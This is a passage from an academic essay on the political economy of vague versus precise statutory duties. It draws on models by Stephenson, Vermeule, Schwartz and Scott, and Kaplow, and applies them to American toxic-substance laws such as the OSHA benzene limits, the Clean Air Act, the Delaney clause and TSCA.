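The disagreement matters because Aranson and colleagues want courts to strike down statutes that leave agencies to make the law. They expect this to produce fewer statutes, since any of the opposing groups could probably block a specific rule that it liked less than the existing law. They welcome this because they think vague delegation mainly helps legislators deliver favours to private groups. Epstein and O'Halloran answer with the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. The exact numbers that filled it came largely from the industries themselves, so precision did not keep private favours out of the law.

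### Spreading risk through agencies and courts

Stephenson drops the assumption that legislators like risk. His legislator is risk-averse and has already decided to vote for a statute with vague provisions, perhaps because more exact ones would take too much time and effort to write. She only has to choose whether an agency or a court will interpret the vague provisions. Her choice depends on the contrast described earlier, between agencies that change direction over the years and courts that vary from question to question.

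Suppose, for example, that each new administration is equally likely to be friendly or hostile to a group, and that its agency answers every question accordingly. A court is equally likely to rule for or against the group on each question, and it never reverses a ruling. In every row of the table below, the group loses half the time on average, but its chance of losing every time varies.

| What the group cares about | Chance of losing every time with an agency | Chance of losing every time with courts |
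|---|---|---|
| One question, over four administrations | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 |
| Four questions, during one administration | 1 in 2 | 1 in 16 |
| Four questions, over four administrations | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |

These odds explain the preferences Stephenson predicts for different groups. The first row applies to a single-industry lobby, the second to a short-lived coalition with many concerns, and the third to a large, lasting group with many concerns, for which agencies and courts spread the risk equally well.

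His own model is more general. The legislator's dissatisfaction with the answer to question n in period t is xₙₜ. She multiplies it by αⁿ, so that less important questions count for less, and by δᵗ, so that later periods count for less. Both α and δ lie between 0 and 1. Apart from an extra term for the costs of inconsistency, her utility is:

U = −E[(Σₙ Σₜ αⁿ δᵗ xₙₜ)²]

E is the average over possible outcomes. Squaring the total makes the legislator risk-averse, because her loss grows faster than the total. If α is low, only one or two questions matter to her, so she can't spread much risk across questions and leans towards an agency. If δ is low, only the near future matters to her, so she gains little from an agency's changes of direction and leans towards courts.

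Inconsistency also causes problems of its own, whatever the legislator thinks of the individual decisions. A senator may not care about car emissions in other states, but if each state's limit differs, cars may cost more in her own state too. Stephenson expects this kind of problem to make legislators favour agencies. He expects them to find courts more attractive where compliance needs large investments that a firm can't reverse, since a company that has just rebuilt its plant doesn't want the rule to change four years later.

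Stephenson adds up all the periods before squaring the total, so a good period can make up for a bad one. This may be true for an industry whose costs are higher under one administration and lower under the next. Later protection doesn't undo a worker's earlier exposure, however, so an agency's changes of direction may spread risk for firms but not for the people their activities endanger.

### Vermeule's objection

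In *The Delegation Lottery*, Vermeule (2006) argues that Stephenson's model is too artificial to explain much about real legislation. Stephenson assumes that legislators write vague duties but specify clearly who will interpret them, whereas many statutes are unclear about both. When legislators leave a duty vague because they lack foresight or cannot agree, they can also leave open, for the same reasons, whether an agency or a court has the last word. They then face one lottery over who interprets the duty and another over what it means.

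He also doubts that the spread of outcomes matters much compared with considerations such as whether the interpreter is an expert, shares the legislator's aims, or will take the blame. He calls the factors in Stephenson's model "second-decimal" considerations. If he is right, their effects may be too small to detect in real votes, which would make the model's predictions testable only in principle.

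Some of the evidence on delegation supports the same conclusion. According to research summarised by Postell (2023), Congress delegates broadly, to politically accountable officials, when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. When control is divided, it delegates narrowly and chooses officials whom the president can't easily influence. The simplest explanation is that legislators write vaguely when they trust the person who will fill in the details. They would do this even if they were indifferent to risk.

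Vermeule raises two more problems. Economists usually treat corporations as risk-neutral, so it is unclear why legislators under pressure from corporations should be risk-averse. And people who enter lotteries usually like risk, so it is puzzling why risk-averse legislators would enter a policy lottery.

A risk-averse legislator may accept a vague statute if the only alternatives are no statute or months of work on an exact one, just as a cautious person may accept a risky operation if the disease is worse. On this explanation, something outside Stephenson's model causes the vagueness. His model can still help explain how much the vagueness harms a particular group, and therefore how hard that group should push for precise terms.

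### After Loper Bright

Stephenson and Vermeule wrote when the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision (1984) still required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute it administered. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means, although they may still give weight to the agency's view. The Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, so the ruling doesn't bind state courts interpreting state laws such as New York's RAISE Act.

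This removes one of Stephenson's simplifications. He assumed, citing *Chevron*, that courts would mostly defer to the agency once Congress had chosen one. He also reasoned that if judges regularly substituted their own views for the agency's, agency and court interpretations would become more alike, and legislators would have less power to choose between the two kinds of lottery.

In the example of the four administrations, the chance of losing every time would rise from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2 for a group that cares about a single question. The group could no longer count on the next election to reverse a bad interpretation. A group with many short-term concerns would gain, because different judges would answer its questions. If Stephenson's account is right, single-industry lobbies now have more reason to ask Congress for exact wording. Workers or residents who depend on one provision may too,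 since a court's loose interpretation could last for the rest of their lives. A strict interpretation would also last longer, but for a risk-averse person that would not make up for the risk of a loose one.

The change is limited because Congress can still give an agency discretion. The Court recognised that some statutes do so expressly, and that others leave flexibility through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases judges check that the agency has stayed within its authority and has reasoned properly. If Congress tells an agency to set an appropriate limit for a pollutant, the agency may still choose between 0 and 20, and the next administration may choose differently. A court would be more likely to decide for itself whether a substance counts as a pollutant. A single statute can therefore contain both an agency lottery over the limit and a court lottery over which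 substances it covers.

Vermeule's second lottery also still exists, but on a smaller scale. When a statute is merely unclear, courts now make the final decision about what it means. But judges may disagree about whether a word like "appropriate" gives the agency a choice or leaves a legal question for the courts. Legislators can remove that doubt by stating expressly that the agency decides.

The effects are mixed for a legislator who wants to avoid blame. She has fewer chances to help constituents, because she can pressure an agency more easily than she can change a court's decision. But Stephenson notes that voters may hold legislators even less responsible for judges' decisions than for agencies' decisions. If she still wants an agency to make the unpopular choice, her safest course is now to say so in the statute, where an election challenger can quote it to voters.

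## Competition between groups and the cost of deciding in advance

The explanations so far are based on what people want. Residents want certainty, large firms can do without it, and legislators want credit without blame. A duty may also be vague for two reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Rival groups may have blocked every precise version, or a precise version may have been too much work to write.

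### Private bodies that draft laws

Much American law begins outside any legislature. The American Law Institute, a society of lawyers, judges and academics that chooses its own members, publishes "restatements" of fields such as contract law. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. State governors appoint the members of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which writes model statutes for the states. States often reject these statutes, but they usually enact the ones they accept as written. The two bodies jointly wrote the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, bank payments and secured loans, among other things.

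In *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz and Scott (1995) treat these bodies as legislatures and argue that their mix of clear and vague provisions depends much more on procedure and on who takes part than on any judgement about which form suits the subject. They work out what will pass, given what each participant wants and the rules of procedure.

Academics usually write the drafts. They tend to want more reform than the typical member, and they know more about the subject. The members must approve each draft but have little time to study it, because the Institute's full membership meets for one week a year and spends at most a day and a half on any one subject. Members who can't tell what a clear new rule would do tend to keep the existing law. When the drafters can't get a clear rule adopted, they propose a vague one, as Scott (2002) argues in *The Rise and Fall of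 Article 2*, and leave the courts to work out what it means.

An interest group without a serious rival can get clear rules, and it wants them because they leave courts little room to undo its victory. When cohesive groups compete, each can block the others' proposals but none can pass its own, so the lawmaking body either changes nothing or agrees on a vague rule.

Some invented numbers show why information matters so much here. Suppose members are considering a clear new rule that will gain 10 if the reform works and lose 12 if it doesn't. A vague version would gain only 4 but lose only 2, because courts could avoid the worst results. If p is the probability that members give to the reform working, the average values are:

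Clear rule: 10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 12

Vague rule: 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

| Members' estimate of p | Clear rule | Vague rule | What members prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5.4 | −0.2 | The existing law |
| 50% | −1 | 1 | The vague rule |
| 70% | 3.4 | 2.2 | The clear rule |

Without outside help, members might put the chance at 50 percent and pass the vague version. If a bankers' association sends a knowledgeable witness and nobody contradicts him, they might raise it to 70 percent and pass the clear one. If a consumer group also sends an equally convincing expert, the estimate could fall back to 50 percent or lower, and members would then pass either the vague version or no reform.

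Members who know that the bankers would praise any rule they liked should discount what the witness tells them. The argument therefore works best if members are somewhat naive or can't judge which facts the witness left out. It also assumes that hearing from both sides leaves members more confused. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) cites a contrary argument by Milgrom and Roberts that even a naive decision maker can decide well after hearing from parties with sufficiently opposed interests, as in a trial. Time may explain the difference, since a court can spend weeks on a single dispute, far more than the Institute's members spend on a whole field of law.

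### The commercial code as a test

The early history of the Uniform Commercial Code fits the theory. Article 2, on sales of goods, was largely the work of the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn and other reformers in the 1940s and 1950s, and it relies heavily on terms such as "reasonableness" and "good faith". The revised articles on payments and secured loans contain many detailed, clear rules, which Schwartz and Scott attribute to the influence of banks and other lenders. But much of this history was already known when they built their model, so it isn't a very demanding test of the theory.

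The revision of Article 2 is a better test. Schwartz and Scott presented a draft of their paper at a conference in January 1994 and predicted that the revision would not bring substantial reform. The two academics leading the revision were in the audience and strongly disagreed. Industry and consumer groups then deadlocked over the main proposals, and both academics resigned in protest when the sponsoring bodies cut the project down to less controversial amendments. The Institute approved those amendments in May 2001, but the commissioners rejected them in August by 89 votes to 53.

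Much of the final dispute between organised groups was about whether Article 2 should cover software, and it produced a vague term. The drafting committee excluded "information" from the definition of goods but didn't define information. For sales that combine goods and information, such as a machine containing software, the proposed official comment left coverage "up to the courts to determine". The commissioners approved this version in 2002.

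Schwartz (2002), in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, claims that the theory made three correct predictions: a revised Article 2 would contain mainly vague terms if it passed, the revised article on secured loans would contain mainly clear rules, and the Institute's restatement on product liability would use terms so empty, in Schwartz's judgment, that they left the law unchanged. Of these subjects, product liability is the closest to a risk statute because it concerns products that injure people.

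He still regards the conclusions as tentative, because the formal work was preliminary and the evidence impressionistic. His main defence is that no critic has found an error in how he and Scott solved the models or offered a rival theory that predicts as well. That is a reasonable reply to critics who only dislike the assumptions. But the theory is hard to refute, because rival groups can produce either vague terms or no law at all, and most failed or disappointing reforms fit one or the other.

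In *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, Mooney joins other scholars in doubting the model's predictive value. He largely agrees with Peter Alces and David Frisch, who point out that ordinary members take part in debates and consider position papers, so they may not depend on the experts as much as the theory requires. Alces and Frisch also see no evidence that committee members favour reform because they represent interest groups, since the members may simply want to improve the law.

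It is also hard to decide which group is dominant. If a researcher treats clear rules that suit banks as proof that banks dominated, the theory can't fail. A fair test would measure each group's influence before the researcher reads the text, perhaps by counting the lawyers each group sent to drafting meetings.

### From private bodies to elected legislatures

Schwartz and Scott didn't seriously compare private bodies with elected legislatures, but they suspected that legislatures would do better. Schwartz's reasons are that elected legislatures have better ways to settle the claims of rival groups and to find relevant facts.

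Legislators can settle such claims by logrolling, which means trading votes on different bills. A member from a district with chemical plants might accept an exact limit on solvents in return for votes for a new road. According to Mooney, Scott claims that private bodies don't trade votes like this, while Alces and Frisch question both that claim and the idea that elected legislators are better informed. If Scott is right, rival groups should deadlock less often in an elected legislature than in a private body, and some of their compromises should be precise.

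Elected legislators also find it harder to do nothing than members of the Institute, whom voters can't remove, because voters may demand a law after an explosion. Rivalry between groups that would lead a private body to keep the old law may therefore lead a legislature to pass a vague new duty of "reasonable care". The prediction of vague terms may apply to elected legislatures better than the prediction of deadlock does.

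Groups also have less reason to lobby over a law they can opt out of. Scott reports evidence that many businesses avoid Article 2 by using private arbitration and the rules of their trade associations, and he suggests that this may have been cheaper for them than lobbying for clearer law. A factory can't contract out of a safety statute, and neither can its neighbours, so both have more reason to lobby over the wording.

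Bos (2025), in *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage*, models a legislator who can accept an interest group's proposal or do the work of drafting her own. The group then lobbies for the proposal and a rival lobbies against it, and each pays for its lobbying whether it wins or loses. In such a model, a group can influence the wording even if it has an organised opponent, because it saves the legislator the work of drafting. An industry with good lawyers may be able to offer her an exact text that scattered residents could not.

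For risk statutes, the competition theory contradicts the risk-bearing view most clearly when affected parties organise. Suppose workers who handle a solvent form a union. Under the risk-bearing view, the union will bargain for exact terms and the duty will become more precise, but under Schwartz and Scott's theory, the union will end the employers' dominance and make a precise duty less likely.

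The theory predicts precise duties where the affected parties are unorganised, because the industry then has no rival. Fiorina also expected precise statutes when the public was unorganised, but he had in mind laws that impose costs on an industry against its wishes. In Schwartz and Scott's account, the industry would want the precise duty and would make sure it was lenient. A researcher would need to examine a duty's strictness as well as its precision to tell these explanations apart.

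Scott finds that the drafting process works well when the parties might change places, as when a buyer may later be a seller. It deadlocks when the gains and losses fall on different groups and are large enough for both to organise. A chemical company will never change places with its neighbours, so the drafting of a risk statute is likely to deadlock if the neighbours organise and to favour the company if they don't.

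### One rule for many activities

Private influence may also affect whether legislators write a general rule for many activities or a specific rule for each. Mahoney and Sanchirico repeat a story by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who heard one farmer's claim against another for breaking a churn. The justice found nothing about churns in the statutes and ruled for the defendant. He needed a general rule about damage to property. Mahoney and Sanchirico treat the choice between general and specific rules as separate from the choice between vague and precise terms. A general rule can be precise, like a speed limit for all vehicles, and a specific one can be vague, like a duty on churn makers to take reasonable care.

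In the model, each person carries on one risky activity. Each unit of care a person takes produces a total benefit of 1, which everyone shares equally, but only that person pays for it. Anyone can lobby over any rule, at a cost, and a naive official averages the requests she receives.

Suppose a unit of care costs 0.6 and gives each of 100 people a benefit of 0.01. The care is worthwhile because its total benefit is 1. But if each activity has its own rule, the person who must take the care pays 0.6 and receives only 0.01, so he lobbies for less care. Each of the others would gain only 0.01 from more care in his activity, which is less than the cost of lobbying. The official therefore hears only from him and requires too little care.

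If one rule covers all 100 activities, he still pays 0.6 for an extra unit of care, but he also receives 0.01 from each of the 100 activities, or 1 in total. He is 0.4 better off and lobbies for more care. The disadvantage is that a general rule ignores differences between activities. If care costs 1.5 in one of them, the rule still requires it there, even though it isn't worth it. The best choice depends on the average costs and benefits of care and on how much they vary between activities.

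This result depends on everyone both creating the danger and being exposed to it. Drivers fit this description well, but the owners of chemical plants may live far from any plant. Even if one rule covers a hundred plants, such an owner pays for his own precautions and gains nothing from precautions at the other plants, so a general rule would do little to change what he lobbies for.

A duty to take reasonable care is usually written in general terms, but it may become specific when courts apply it. A court that decides what reasonable care requires of churn makers is in effect making a rule for churn makers. The churn maker will be there to argue its side, unlike most of the people who benefit from safe churns. Vague wording can therefore delay the influence that Mahoney and Sanchirico describe without removing it. Galanter's repeat players also have the advantage in court, since they can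 choose which cases to fight.

### The cost of deciding in advance

A simpler explanation is the cost of drafting. Legislators can pay for research in advance and write a precise duty, or they can write an open-ended one and leave much of the work until a firm asks its lawyers what to do or a court hears a case. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) was an early analysis of this choice, which Diver and Kaplow developed further.

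Suppose a precise duty costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while an open-ended duty costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. After n cases, the total costs are:

Precise duty: 1,000 + n

Open-ended duty: 100 + 10n

The totals are equal when 900 = 9n, so the precise duty is cheaper after 100 cases.

| Number of cases | Precise duty | Open-ended duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
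| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 |

The result depends heavily on what counts as a case. If only lawsuits count, a precise duty would almost never be worth its cost, because catastrophic accidents are so rare. But a firm also has to work out what the law requires when it builds a plant or changes a process, even if nothing ever goes wrong. If 200 plants each need to interpret the duty once, that makes 200 cases, which is enough to make the precise duty cheaper. Precise terms can therefore be justified even for a hazard that rarely leads to a lawsuit.

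The explanation fits the way many statutes mix vague and precise provisions. Legislators can choose a maximum fine or a reporting deadline fairly easily, but they may need years of research to list the safeguards that a dangerous process requires. We would therefore expect precise penalties and deadlines alongside an open-ended duty of care.

The cost of deciding in advance does not explain Montana's old speed law well. Few legal questions arise more often than how fast a person may drive, yet the law set exact limits mainly for night, when fewer people drive. Daytime conditions may vary more, but different limits for different roads could have dealt with at least some of that variation.

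Precedent can make the open-ended duty cheaper. Suppose the first court decision costs 10 and settles the question, so that each later case costs only 1. The open-ended duty then costs 109 + n in total, which is always less than 1,000 + n. However, the legislature's 1,000 probably pays for a careful study, and a court that spends 10 hasn't done one. Kaplow notes that the parties to an ordinary negligence dispute with modest stakes won't commission numerous expert studies. The resulting precedent may therefore be a poor rule, and other firms will have to follow it.

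Detail also has benefits that may justify its cost. Kaplow imagines complicated rules on which routes trucks carrying hazardous substances may use. Most drivers never carry such loads and can ignore the rules, while the few who often do will learn them. High spending on compliance therefore doesn't prove that a law is too detailed, because the spending may come mainly from firms whose behaviour most needs to change.

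Diver recommends that rulemakers weigh all these effects and choose the wording with the greatest net benefit to society. For pilots, they would aim to require retirement when the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of training a replacement. This recommendation explains what rulemakers actually do only if they take the costs to other people into account.

Legislators may not choose the duty that costs society least. The legislature pays to write the law, while firms and courts pay most of the cost of applying it. Suppose legislators count all of the first cost but only a tenth of the second. Over n cases, they compare 1,000 + 0.1n for a precise duty with 100 + n for a vague one, so the precise duty looks cheaper to them only after 1,000 cases. For society it is cheaper after 100, so between 100 and 1,000 cases legislators will write a vague duty that costs society more. Diver lists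 this kind of gap between private and social preferences, along with imperfect information, as the two most likely causes of badly drafted regulations.

Interest groups can widen or narrow this gap. If a trade association pays for the research and gives legislators an exact text, their drafting cost falls from 1,000 to almost nothing, so they may pass a precise duty even for a rare hazard. But the association will choose the number in that duty. The cost explanation and the competition theory therefore overlap, because the group that can supply a clear rule cheaply is often the one that benefits from it.

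### When only firms know the costs

Research before the law passes can't always find the right number, because sometimes only the firms know how much a precaution would cost them. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows how an open-ended duty can help a regulator estimate those costs. The regulator first announces a broad duty, such as "due care", and uses the firms' responses to estimate their costs before setting a requirement for all of them. The paper's main example is how much capital banks must hold, but the model also covers pollution and safety.

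Suppose a filter at a plant is worth 30 to the neighbours. The regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it costs the firm 20 and a 20 percent chance that it costs 50. If she has to decide now, she will require the filter, because the average net benefit is positive:

0.8 × (30 − 20) + 0.2 × (30 − 50) = 4

If she knew the cost, she would require the filter only when it was cheap. The average net benefit would then be 0.8 × 10 = 8, so learning the cost could be worth up to 4 per plant.

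She can often learn it if there are many small firms. A firm that can install a filter cheaply may do so early, because refitting the plant later would cost more. No single small firm can mislead her by waiting. If most plants soon have filters, she can infer that filters are cheap. But some firms will spend money on filters that she later decides not to require, and others will have to pay to refit.

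A large firm can take advantage of the same process. Suppose the only firm could install a filter now for 20 or refit later for 35. If it waits until the regulator inspects the plant, a refit will cost more than the 30 it is worth, so she won't order one. The firm saves 20, and the neighbours have no filter. Because any firm in this position would wait, the open-ended duty produces a net benefit of 0, compared with an average of 4 from requiring the filter at the start.

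Kotowski and colleagues conclude that poor knowledge favours an open-ended duty only under some conditions. Such a duty works better when firms' costs are very uncertain and late changes cost little, and worse when one firm is large enough to influence the requirement. Their model leaves out the cost of writing the law and assumes perfect enforcement by a regulator who wants the best result for society. It also compares total costs and benefits without accounting for who bears them, such as neighbours who may be breathing unfiltered air while the regulator learns.

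In the model, large firms have a reason to prefer open terms that doesn't depend on diversification. Even a risk-neutral firm would prefer them if it could win a milder requirement by holding back. A small firm has no such influence but may still have to pay for a refit, so it may prefer to know the requirement from the start. The risk-bearing view also predicts that large firms will mind vagueness less than small ones, so this pattern alone can't show which explanation is correct.

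### Where the explanations disagree

Rare or poorly understood hazards are weak tests of these explanations, because more than one of them can account for a vague duty. A common, well-understood hazard with organised groups on both sides is a better test. For such a hazard, the risk-bearing view and the cost explanation predict a precise duty. The lottery and competition theories predict a vague one, though the competition theory may instead predict no duty at all.

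| Explanation | When groups compete | When cases are rare | When knowledge is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bear risk | More precise, because organised affected parties bargain for certainty and accept a somewhat weaker duty | Rarity alone changes little; demand for precision depends on how much each person could lose | Affected parties still want exact terms, even if the number is rough |
| Legislators prefer an uncertain outcome | Vague, because legislators avoid choosing a loser or prefer the policy lottery | No clear prediction | Vague, because legislators can't tell whom an exact rule would anger |
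| Competition between groups | Vague terms or deadlock | No direct prediction; vague if groups stay away and reformers do the drafting | Vague terms or no change, unless one unopposed group supplies the information and gets a clear rule |
| Cost of deciding in advance | No direct effect | Vague, because few cases share the cost of writing a precise duty | Usually vague, because research is expensive and a regulator can learn from firms; precise if a large firm could gain by holding back |

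## What health, workplace and environmental statutes show

We can roughly test these explanations against four American laws on toxic substances, which cover chemicals at work, toxic air pollution, food additives and industrial chemicals. In each case Congress or the courts changed the duty while the hazard stayed much the same, so we can ask who wanted the change and why.

### Benzene and "to the extent feasible"

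The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required the Secretary of Labor to set limits on toxic substances at work. Each limit had to be the one that best ensured, "to the extent feasible", that no employee would suffer material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

Unions had supported a bill under which no employee would suffer any impairment of health. Business groups preferred the Nixon administration's bill, which contained no criteria for setting limits. Senator Jacob Javits proposed the words about feasibility because the union-backed bill might have required absolute safety even where nobody could achieve it. The phrase was a compromise between two organised sides, as the competition theory predicts. The compromise fits the risk-bearing view less well, because these workers accepted a weaker duty without getting exact terms in return.

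The Occupational Safety and Health Act also produced some exact limits by letting the Secretary of Labor adopt existing technical standards without the usual rulemaking for the first two years. In 1971 he took his benzene limit of 10 parts per million from the American National Standards Institute, a private body. This fits the cost explanation, since someone else had already paid to work out the number.

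In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene to 1 part per million. Benzene causes leukaemia and OSHA knew of no safe level, so it believed it had to set the lowest limit that was feasible for industry. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the new limit, a union federation defended it, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four.

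Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, relied on a different part of the act, which defines workplace limits as ones "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. He took this to mean that OSHA must first show a significant risk. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) calls the decision a landmark for quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely an exposure is to cause illness. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing gasoline vapour might well be. The court had made the duty more exact, but it left a millionfold gap between these two examples.

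Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason: he thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed the Secretary a choice it should have made itself. He called the feasibility requirement "a legislative mirage", meaning that some members saw it and others didn't, and that each could see in it whatever he liked. In a 1981 dissent about cotton dust, he added that the requirement's wording hid a disagreement Congress couldn't settle. This supports the competition theory more than the lottery explanation, because members who each expect a favourable reading can vote for a vague duty without liking risk, as the railway debates also showed.

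OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk, after workers had waited nine years for it. OSHA also tried to update hundreds of the borrowed limits at once, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that it had to show a significant risk for each substance. Many of the 1971 limits therefore stayed in force, however old the science behind them.

### Toxic air pollutants

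In the same year as the workplace act, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit their emissions with "an ample margin of safety". If a pollutant causes cancer and has no known safe dose, a strict reading could forbid all emissions, which might close whole industries.

In *Congress, the Supreme Court, and the Quiet Revolution in Administrative Law*, Shapiro and Glicksman (1988) distinguish an agency's discretion over whether to regulate from its discretion over how. The EPA had wide discretion over whether a pollutant was dangerous enough to list. Once it listed one, it had to issue limits on a fixed timetable, with little room to consider the cost. An official who didn't want to shut factories could avoid setting limits by leaving the pollutant off the list.

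The EPA listed few pollutants. Rosenthal and colleagues quote the environmental lawyer David Doniger, who told a Senate subcommittee in 1989 that the agency had regulated just seven cancer-causing pollutants, and only some of their industrial sources. The 1970 wording fits the blame-shifting account well, because legislators could take credit for a strict promise while the EPA had to choose between closing factories and appearing to neglect public health.

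Congress made the Clean Air Act much more exact in 1990. The amendments listed 189 pollutants and set deadlines for regulating the industries that emit them. In most industries, existing plants had to be at least as clean as the average of the cleanest 12 percent. The competition theory would have predicted vague terms or deadlock, because environmental groups and industry were both well organised by 1989.

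Distrust of the EPA probably explains much of this change. Shapiro and Glicksman, writing before the amendments, describe how Congress had already tightened other environmental laws because members thought the EPA acted too slowly or against the purposes of its statutes. The 1990 list took away the discretion the EPA had used to avoid acting. None of the four explanations centres on distrust, but distrust as an explanation fits the research Postell summarised, in which Congress delegates less to officials it doesn't trust.

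The cost explanation also fits, because Congress still didn't work out an emission limit for each pollutant. The 12 percent formula let the EPA base limits on what the cleanest plants had already achieved, much as the regulator in Kotowski and colleagues' model learns about costs by watching firms. Because the requirement depends on the cleanest plants, one large firm in an industry with many plants would also find it hard to weaken the requirement by holding back on emission cuts.

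Congress considered a more exact approach. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the main House and Senate proposals of 1989 would have used numerical levels of cancer risk to set emission limits. The final law used such a number only to decide when the EPA had to consider stricter limits. If a plant's emissions still gave the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, the EPA had to apply the old "ample margin of safety" test again.

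A numerical risk level is also less exact than it looks. Rosenthal and colleagues imagine a law requiring less dioxin in freshwater fish until the average sport fisherman's added lifetime risk of cancer is below one in a million. If risk rises in proportion to the amount of dioxin eaten, the highest permitted concentration is:

Concentration = 0.000001 ÷ (risk per unit of dioxin × amount of fish eaten)

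If the agency halves its estimate of how much fish a person eats, the permitted concentration doubles, even though the number in the statute stays the same. The agency still has to choose the estimates, and Rosenthal and colleagues point out that federal agencies had no uniform guidelines for doing so.

The environmental groups' complaints only partly fit the risk-bearing view. The groups objected to how the open-ended duty had worked, but it had produced very little protection, so they could expect a more exact duty to provide more protection on average as well as more certainty. Even a resident who didn't mind risk would have wanted the change.

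### The Delaney clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, forbids any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Green notes in *The Role of Congress in Risk Management* (1986) that officials applied it even when the animals had eaten far more of the chemical than any person would.

The clause is hard to reconcile with three of the predictions. People who ate processed food were a scattered group, so the risk-bearing view predicts vague terms. The competition theory predicts that an industry without an organised rival will get clear but lenient terms, but the clause's terms were clear and very strict. The cost explanation usually predicts vague terms when knowledge is poor, though a total ban is an exception because legislators can set the limit at zero without knowing what dose is safe.

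Fiorina's blame-shifting account fits better, because a legislator could claim credit for protecting the public from an organised industry, as Delaney did with the clause that still carries his name.

The ban was easy to write but became hard to apply as chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces and laboratories tested more substances on animals. The clause also covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, so a pesticide could be lawful on fresh tomatoes but unlawful in tomato paste. The EPA tried to exempt residues whose risk was negligible, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause allowed no such exception.

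In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's combined exposure through food and other sources. Green quotes a 1958 Senate committee report that used almost the same words to explain what "safe" meant for food additives generally. Congress therefore replaced a precise duty with an open-ended one that regulators had been interpreting for decades.

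Pesticide and food companies wanted relief from the ban. Environmental and consumer groups wanted a single health-based test for fresh and processed food, and extra protection for children. Both sides got much of what they wanted, and nobody in the House voted against the bill. The competition theory correctly predicts open terms here, but it could equally have predicted deadlock. The 1992 ruling probably prevented deadlock by giving industry a strong reason to bargain.

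One reason groups representing consumers gave up an exact ban is that a pesticide residue isn't allowed in food until the EPA finds it safe. If officials can't decide whether the evidence shows a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, the product stays off the market, so their doubt mostly hurts the company. Green makes a similar point by contrasting additives, which their makers must show to be safe, with flammable fabrics, where the government had to justify its limits.

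In the earlier example of the resident and the filter, by contrast, the firm could carry on unless a court read its duty strictly, so the resident bore the risk of a loose reading. If the risk-bearing view is right, affected parties should therefore demand exact terms most strongly where an activity may continue until somebody proves it harmful. They have less reason to object to vague wording where a firm needs permission first.

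The Delaney clause still covers ordinary additives, and a similar clause covers colourings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration relied on the colourings clause to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans.

### "Unreasonable risk" in chemical law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", using the "least burdensome" adequate requirements. In a report Green quotes, a House committee told the EPA to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits society would lose, taking account of possible substitutes. The committee didn't want a formal analysis that put a money value on each risk. Its report listed factors to consider without specifying their weights, like Montana's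 old list of factors for choosing a speed.

In the same act, Congress set dates for ending the manufacture and most uses of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily chemicals used in electrical equipment. This duty was much more precise than the open-ended one for chemicals in general. The cost explanation fits this difference, because scientists already knew a good deal about PCBs, while nobody could have studied the tens of thousands of other chemicals in time. The competition theory fits too, since PCBs had only one American manufacturer, Monsanto, which was already leaving the business.

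The open-ended part produced little regulation. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a government audit that counted 22 actions controlling five substances between 1976 and 1990. In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate.

Congress revised the act in 2016 but kept the words "unreasonable risk". It told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a risk was unreasonable and to consider it only when choosing how to restrict the chemical. It also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and set deadlines for evaluating chemicals. These changes made the central duty stricter and the procedure more exact, but the duty remained open-ended.

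By then the chemical industry wanted a new law, partly because states were passing their own restrictions and a federal law could override some of them. Both sides were organised and the central duty stayed vague, as the competition theory predicts. The cost explanation accounts for the exact deadlines. In 2024 the EPA used the revised act to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the United States, 35 years after its first attempt.

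Competition between opposing groups can't be the only cause of vague duties, however. Green describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress passed within two years of its conception, before the nuclear power industry existed and before anyone had a record of injuries to present. The act's main safety test was only whether a licence would be "inimical to the health and safety of the public". Opposing groups are unlikely to have blocked a more exact test, because their dispute had barely begun. Poor knowledge better explains the vagueness, together with Green's suggestion that Congress mainly wanted to promote nuclear power and meant to regulate it gently.

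### Larger samples of statutes

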